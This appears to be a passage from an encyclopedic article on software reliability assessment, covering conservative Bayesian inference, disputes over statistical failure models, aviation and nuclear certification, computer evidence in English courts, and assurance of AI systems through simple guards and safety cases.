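Bishop and colleagues thought this result too conservative to be practical. It assumes that a system that misses its target will fail on every demand, which few assessors believe. A small amount of testing rules that out. The worst case is then a system that fails often enough to matter but still has a fair chance of passing the tests. If the assessor starts with 99% confidence that the pfd is below 5 × 10^-4, the worst-case mean is about 0.0105 before testing and 0.00057 after only 50 demands without a failure.

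However many further tests the system passes, the worst-case mean never falls below 5 × 10^-4. The assessor has not said how the 99% is spread below that figure, so the worst case puts all of it at the top. One remedy, which works even for a system with one channel, is to give some prior probability to the software having no faults. As the system handles more demands without failing, that probability rises and the mean can fall further.

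### Conservative Bayesian inference

This method grew into conservative Bayesian inference. In an ordinary Bayesian analysis, the assessor chooses a complete prior, often one that makes the mathematics convenient. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can justify. The analyst then considers every prior that fits those beliefs and reports the worst conclusion any of them gives after testing. The worst prior can differ from claim to claim, so the analyst has to repeat the calculation for each claim.

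Salako and Zhao applied this to doubts about whether test results are independent. Besides the pfd, their model has a second parameter, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. In the extreme case where this probability is 1, the program either passes every test or fails every test. A program with a pfd of 10^-3 then has a 99.9% chance of passing a million tests, the same as its chance of passing one.

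In one set of examples, an assessor wanted to show a pfd below 10^-4 and thought there was a 5% probability that the test results were positively correlated. As failure-free tests accumulated, the assessor's worst-case confidence rose at first, then fell towards zero. An assessor who assumed independence would have become almost certain that the system was good enough.

If the tests are sound, even a program with a pfd of 10^-5 will probably fail at some point in a million demands, so a very long run without failures starts to suggest that the tests are too easy or that the oracle is missing failures. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) even found cases in which a record without failures supports less confidence than one with some failures.

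These are worst-case results, so they do not show that more testing usually makes software less trustworthy. The fall also depends on assuming that the program has at least one fault. Salako and Zhao's preliminary results suggested that independence does much less harm if the assessor allows some chance that the program has no faults.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives a general solution for an assessor who divides the possible pfds into ranges and assigns a probability to each. Salako and Muhammad compared it with a uniform prior, which treats all pfds from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With that prior, 4,602 demands without a failure give a 99% chance of surviving the next 46. When they kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges, and assumed the worst about where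 the pfd lies within each, the assessor needed between about 39,000 and 47,000 failure-free demands for the same 99% chance, depending on where the ranges began and ended.

The smooth shape of the uniform prior reduced the number of tests needed here by roughly 35,000 or more, even though this prior is often presented as a way to express ignorance. But the assessor in this comparison had said very little about the pfd, placing almost all the probability in the top range, which ran from 10^-4 or less to 1. An assessor with good evidence against high pfds could need fewer tests.

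A single failure can make the target unreachable. With the uniform prior, the assessor can always make up for a failure with more successful tests, and about 9,200 demands in total are enough after one failure. In the conservative analysis, no number of successes after a failure is enough if the top range begins above about 2.2 × 10^-4. Those successes can at best lower the worst-case pfd to the bottom of that range, where the system would have less than the required 99% chance of surviving 46 more demands. To reach the target, the assessor would then need evidence from outside the test that justifies more detailed beliefs about low pfds.

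## Disputes and uses: certification, nuclear power, courts and AI

### Should software failure have a probability?

All of these methods put a probability on software failure, which some safety engineers think is a mistake. Daniels and Tudor (2022) argued this in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, published in the first issue of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's journal. They said that engineers can predict hardware failures statistically because they understand the mechanisms, such as corrosion and fatigue, but that software has no such mechanisms. In their view, software either gives the right output or does not, so its reliability should be stated as 1 or 0.

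They mainly criticized the Bernoulli process, the model behind the formula (1 − p)^n, in which every run has the same chance of failing regardless of earlier runs. Suppose a program adds one to a counter each time it runs, and fails when the counter passes 65,535. Someone who had watched 65,535 successful runs would be very confident in the program, but the next run would fail. Similarly, a program that cannot handle 29 February and started on 1 March 2016 would run for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fail on 29 February 2020.

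Daniels and Tudor concluded that such models create exaggerated confidence in tests and service records. They were worried because companies were pressing regulators to accept off-the-shelf software based on its service history. They conceded that the model might suit a simple interlock that keeps no memory of earlier runs.

Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, answered that these examples show people misusing statistics. If a program's behaviour depends on the date, a fair test has to sample the dates when people will use it, and leaving some out is a textbook mistake. They had published guidance on programs with memory for the European Space Agency in 1997. They also thought the Bernoulli model was reasonable for a reactor protection system, because a year may pass between demands and one outcome is unlikely to affect the next.

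In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) complained that Daniels and Tudor never defined a trial. He described a shutdown device that clears its memory after every command, so it starts each demand in the same state and no counter can build up. If memory survives from one run to the next, the runs are not Bernoulli trials and the assessor should use another model. Ladkin thanked Littlewood and Strigini for their comments, so the two replies are not entirely independent.

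These replies rebut the claim that the model is "fundamentally flawed", but they make the practical problem look easier than it is. The leap-day example is worrying because the assessor may not know that the program uses the date. Advice to sample every relevant input helps only someone who knows what the inputs are. Ladkin accepted the real difficulty of hidden inputs, which often arise because a program relies on library code that nobody has analysed.

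Daniels and Tudor also had a point when they denied that running a million copies for an hour is as informative as running one copy for a million hours. Ladkin thought the two experiments were equivalent, which is true if every trial starts from a clean state. But if the counter in Daniels and Tudor's example went up once a minute, it would overflow after about 45 days, so no one-hour test would reach the overflow.

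Daniels and Tudor's proposed alternative is weaker. They wanted developers to follow aviation's software guidance, use mathematical proof where feasible and take more care over requirements. In support, they pointed out that 27,012 commercial jets were in service, and that in nearly 30 years nobody had blamed the loss of an airliner in passenger service on software that failed to meet its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini agreed that the record was extraordinary, but observed that an argument from 30 years of experience is itself statistical, and imprecise.

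By a rough calculation, that many jets, each flying 3,300 hours a year, would fly a billion hours in about eleven years. A billion hours without such an accident would support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 3 × 10^-9 per hour. This is impressive, but it is an average over many systems, so it is weaker evidence about the next new one. It also leaves out accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were unsafe. Daniels and Tudor themselves put the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in that category.

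Littlewood and Strigini objected to relying on a development method's record, much as they had in 1993. They argued that someone would first have to show that most of the earlier systems had achieved 10^-9, and that following the guidance was the reason. Even then, they expected the remaining doubt to imply too high a chance of catastrophe over the next aircraft type's lifetime, though testing and operation could reduce it.

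In support of mathematical proof, Daniels and Tudor cited a 2018 trial at Warwick University in which reviewers looked for 48 errors planted in automotive software. Manual review, an existing tool and a proof-based tool made by Tudor's company, D-RisQ, each found all 48. The D-RisQ tool also found an unplanted error and was 60–80% faster. The trial is decent evidence that the tool saves time, but poor evidence about reliability because every method found every planted error.

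Refusing to use statistics also has drawbacks. Ladkin had a colleague, Michael, whose company makes industrial sensors with software that has not caused a failure in decades. The company wrote the software before the international standard IEC 61508 existed, and the standard nominally requires the company to rewrite it for new safety-critical uses. Rewriting it might introduce new bugs. Without some way to weigh the service record, Michael cannot justify keeping the old software.

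The two sides agree that nobody can show a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour by testing. They disagree about more modest targets, where Littlewood and Strigini have the better case, provided that the assessor understands the system's inputs and memory.

### Aviation and industrial standards

Aviation authorities rely on a document called DO-178 when certifying airliner software. The committee that wrote it considered numerical requirements for software errors but rejected them because no available method gave results "in which confidence can be placed" at the level required. The 2011 edition, DO-178C, also warns engineers not to infer a failure rate from the level of care a team took in developing its software.

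DO-178 relies on good practice instead. The 1992 edition, which Littlewood and colleagues described in their 1998 report, grades software by how badly a failure could affect the aircraft and has more than 60 objectives. About 60% of them concern the development process, such as planning and control of changes, and the rest concern the product, such as how thoroughly the team has tested it. Developers must be able to trace each test back to the specification. The study group found no independent evidence that these objectives were necessary or sufficient for safe software, only the experience of people who used them.

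The group also visited Boeing to discuss the flight control software of the 777, which had about 250,000 lines of code. The engineers estimated that only about a fifth of it controlled the aircraft, while the rest managed redundancy and maintenance. Boeing had considered writing several diverse versions but chose to write one. The software was therefore a single point of failure, and its failure rate needed to be even lower than the 10^-9 per hour required of the whole system. As the group understood it, Boeing's representatives thought the right requirement for software was no failures at all, supported by a non-statistical argument. Littlewood's later idea of possible perfection is similar, but it includes a probability that the argument is wrong.

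Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that it was unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when engineers quantified the other risks. They wrote that the authorities required a very low probability of failure, could not confirm it, and so accepted "some other, insufficient method". They traced the habit to hardware certification, where certifiers had traditionally ignored design faults too. That was sometimes reasonable because the designs were simple and changed slowly.

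By 2011, other people were using the paper to defend DO-178. They reasoned that if nobody can demonstrate 10^-9, the committee was right not to ask for a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini thought this overlooked the value of a calculation that reveals weak grounds for confidence, which is that the public can see what risk it is being asked to take. They suggested that regulators could set a less demanding target for some systems, at least early in their service, and openly treat the choice as a political decision about acceptable risk. Their paper supports the premise that nobody can demonstrate 10^-9, but it does not follow that good practice is enough.

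Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, has taken a position closer to Littlewood's. Daniels and Tudor report that it will not accept good development practice alone as protection against a total loss of flight controls. They trace this policy to a draft that EASA never formally issued. The draft relied on an American position paper, since withdrawn, that cited three papers on design diversity by Littlewood and his colleagues. Daniels and Tudor say that these papers do not appear to support the policy. They are right that the papers do not show that diverse software is reliable enough, but Littlewood's work does support the more basic point that good practice leaves serious doubt.

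IEC 61508, which covers safety systems across industry, makes more use of numbers. A table in an advisory annex shows how much failure-free experience existing software needs at each of the standard's four levels. The figures for demands follow the 4.6/p rule for 99% confidence, so the highest level, where the pfd may have to be as low as 10^-5, requires 460,000 failure-free demands. Ladkin agreed with Daniels and Tudor that an engineer cannot use a number from this table without checking that its assumptions hold, and wrote that consultants have many stories of clients who want to skip that check.

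The standard also recommends development practices for each level. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that its users still did not agree on what reliability someone could claim after following these practices.

### Sizewell B and the UK EPR

Sizewell B's computerised protection system was controversial before the reactor opened. According to The Independent's *Doubts are voiced on Sizewell safety* (1992), the government's advisory committee on nuclear safety, of which Littlewood was a member, formally raised its concerns that June. Members feared that such complex software would contain undetected design faults, and that the back-up system did not cover every kind of accident. The nuclear inspectorate asked the operator, Nuclear Electric, to consider extending the back-up. The company denied that the back-up was inadequate.

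The dispute soon reached Parliament. A minister reported six letters from MPs and about 300 pre-printed postcards from the public, according to Hansard (1993), the official record of debates. The British Computer Society, the professional body for computing, sent an open letter about the system's safety. The inspectorate replied that it was already looking into every safety issue the letter raised, and Nuclear Electric saw no reason to change the design (Hansard, 1993).

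According to Littlewood and Strigini's 2022 letter, in the end the software had to meet only a pfd no worse than 10^-3, which engineers eventually demonstrated with high confidence by statistical testing. This modest target was enough because the plant had other protection, including a secondary system with no software. The protection system as a whole needed a pfd of 10^-7, so the rest of it had to reduce the probability of failure by a further factor of about 10,000.

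The 1998 study group called the cost very high for the "rather modest integrity" that the regulator accepted. A trade magazine later suggested that the independent checking had been excessive because it found no faults. Littlewood, Strigini and others replied in a letter, *Search for the Unnecessary* (Courtois, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2002), that the main purpose of checking is to gain justified confidence. This is correct as long as the checks could have found serious faults. A clean result was worth more here because so many people had doubted the software beforehand.

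The magazine article had proposed saving money with Bayesian belief networks, which combine many expert judgments into one probability. Littlewood had used Bayesian methods for decades, but he and his co-signatories thought this claim dangerous. One variable in the article's example depended on seven others. Even if each had only two possible values, an expert would have to judge 128 combinations. The signatories called it "ludicrous" to think that anyone could do this believably.

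French regulators avoided numerical claims for software. The utility EDF persuaded their technical advisers that no meaningful reliability figure was possible. But EDF still had to choose a number when it studied how sensitive a plant's risk was to its computers. It assumed a pfd of 10^-5 for the hardware and 2 × 10^-5 with software included, in effect assigning 10^-5 to the software.

British regulators set a limit on claims instead. The 10^-4 guideline mentioned in the 1993 paper came from a 1991 draft guide. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), guidance for inspectors from what is now the Office for Nuclear Regulation, kept that figure. Its supporting references included the 1998 study group's report and *Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, both of which Littlewood had helped to write. His and Strigini's objection to a universal limit does not rule out a limit for one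 kind of system, and 10^-4 is close to the lowest failure probability that testing can demonstrate.

ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) still gives 10^-4 as the best figure anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system, but leaves room for a stronger claim if software engineering improves. Its next major review is due in December 2026. Without a robust justification, the claim should be no better than about 0.3. To claim a better figure than that, an operator must show that the developers did excellent work and that independent assessors have examined the finished product. The guide highly recommends statistical testing, but inspectors should expect the case for software to rest mainly on other evidence. Where the most important safety functions need diverse systems and one of those systems is computer-based, another should work without a computer.

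Statistical testing has also spread to smaller equipment. REF 2021, the British assessment of university research, includes a case study on "smart devices", which are instruments containing software. The researchers found that the hard part was simulating realistic reactor accidents and drawing test cases from them at random, not the statistical formula.

Most of the other figures in a plant's overall risk model are best estimates, so a deliberately pessimistic limit for software can make software look like the main danger when it is not. A research report for ONR found that a lack of guidance on this point had led to inconsistency and confusion among risk analysts.

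In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that targets were becoming stricter without matching progress in showing that systems met them. Their example was the UK EPR, the French reactor design now under construction at Hinkley Point C. Its protection system needed a pfd no worse than 10^-9, a hundred times stricter than the figure for Sizewell B. Under the British limit, one computer-based system could be credited with a pfd no better than 10^-4. The designers would have to get the remaining factor of 100,000 from other systems and show that these would not fail at the same time.

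This problem has not stopped the project. EDF Energy (2012) records that the design's safety report has included a section on justifying software, with statistical testing, since 2011. In March 2024, inspectors visited the site in Erlangen, Germany, where the supplier was testing Hinkley Point C's protection system. ONR (2024) described the system as large and complex, and testing as a significant part of its safety justification.

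### Computer evidence in court

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, recommended repealing this rule, and Parliament did so in 1999.

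Ladkin, Littlewood, Thimbleby and Thomas argued in *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence* (2020) that neither rule reflects how software behaves. Large programs nearly always contain faults, and a fault may affect only a few users in unusual circumstances. It is therefore unrealistic to expect proof that such a program works perfectly, or to assume that a particular output is right because the program usually works.

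The Post Office prosecuted about 700 people who ran its branches, mostly because of shortfalls recorded by its accounting system, Horizon. In December 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so. Defendants had needed evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and its supplier held the technical records. In 2024, Parliament passed an act to quash the convictions.

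Good average reliability does not settle such a case. Suppose each branch account has a 1 in 10,000 chance of showing a false shortfall in any given month. With 10,000 branches, there will be about one false shortfall a month. Investigators look for branches with shortfalls, so the accounts they examine will contain these errors far more often than 1 time in 10,000.

Littlewood also contributed to proposals for reform in 2021 and 2022. He and his co-authors wanted the party relying on a computer record to disclose the system's known faults and how its owners managed them, so that a court could judge whether to trust the record. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on how criminal courts should treat evidence produced by software.

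### Assuring AI

Bloomfield and Rushby, two of Littlewood's collaborators, apply this thinking to AI in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They start from the principle that engineers should understand a critical component's behaviour almost completely. They consider this infeasible for machine learning, so they recommend relying on machine learning as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler, conventionally engineered systems that can block dangerous behaviour. This design resembles the complex channel and simple monitor that Littlewood and Rushby analysed in 2012.

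Bloomfield and Rushby recognise that the guard may itself need machine learning. For example, a guard that stops a self-driving car from hitting other vehicles must first detect them. Such a guard is too complex for anyone to believe that it might be perfect, and it may misread the same scenes as the system it guards. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss ways to reduce this dependence, including diverse methods of perception and narrow limits on the conditions in which the system may operate.

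Confidence is also hard to measure for the most advanced general-purpose models. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby to an argument that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. They found it difficult to quantify their confidence in the conclusion, but trying to do so helped them improve the argument.
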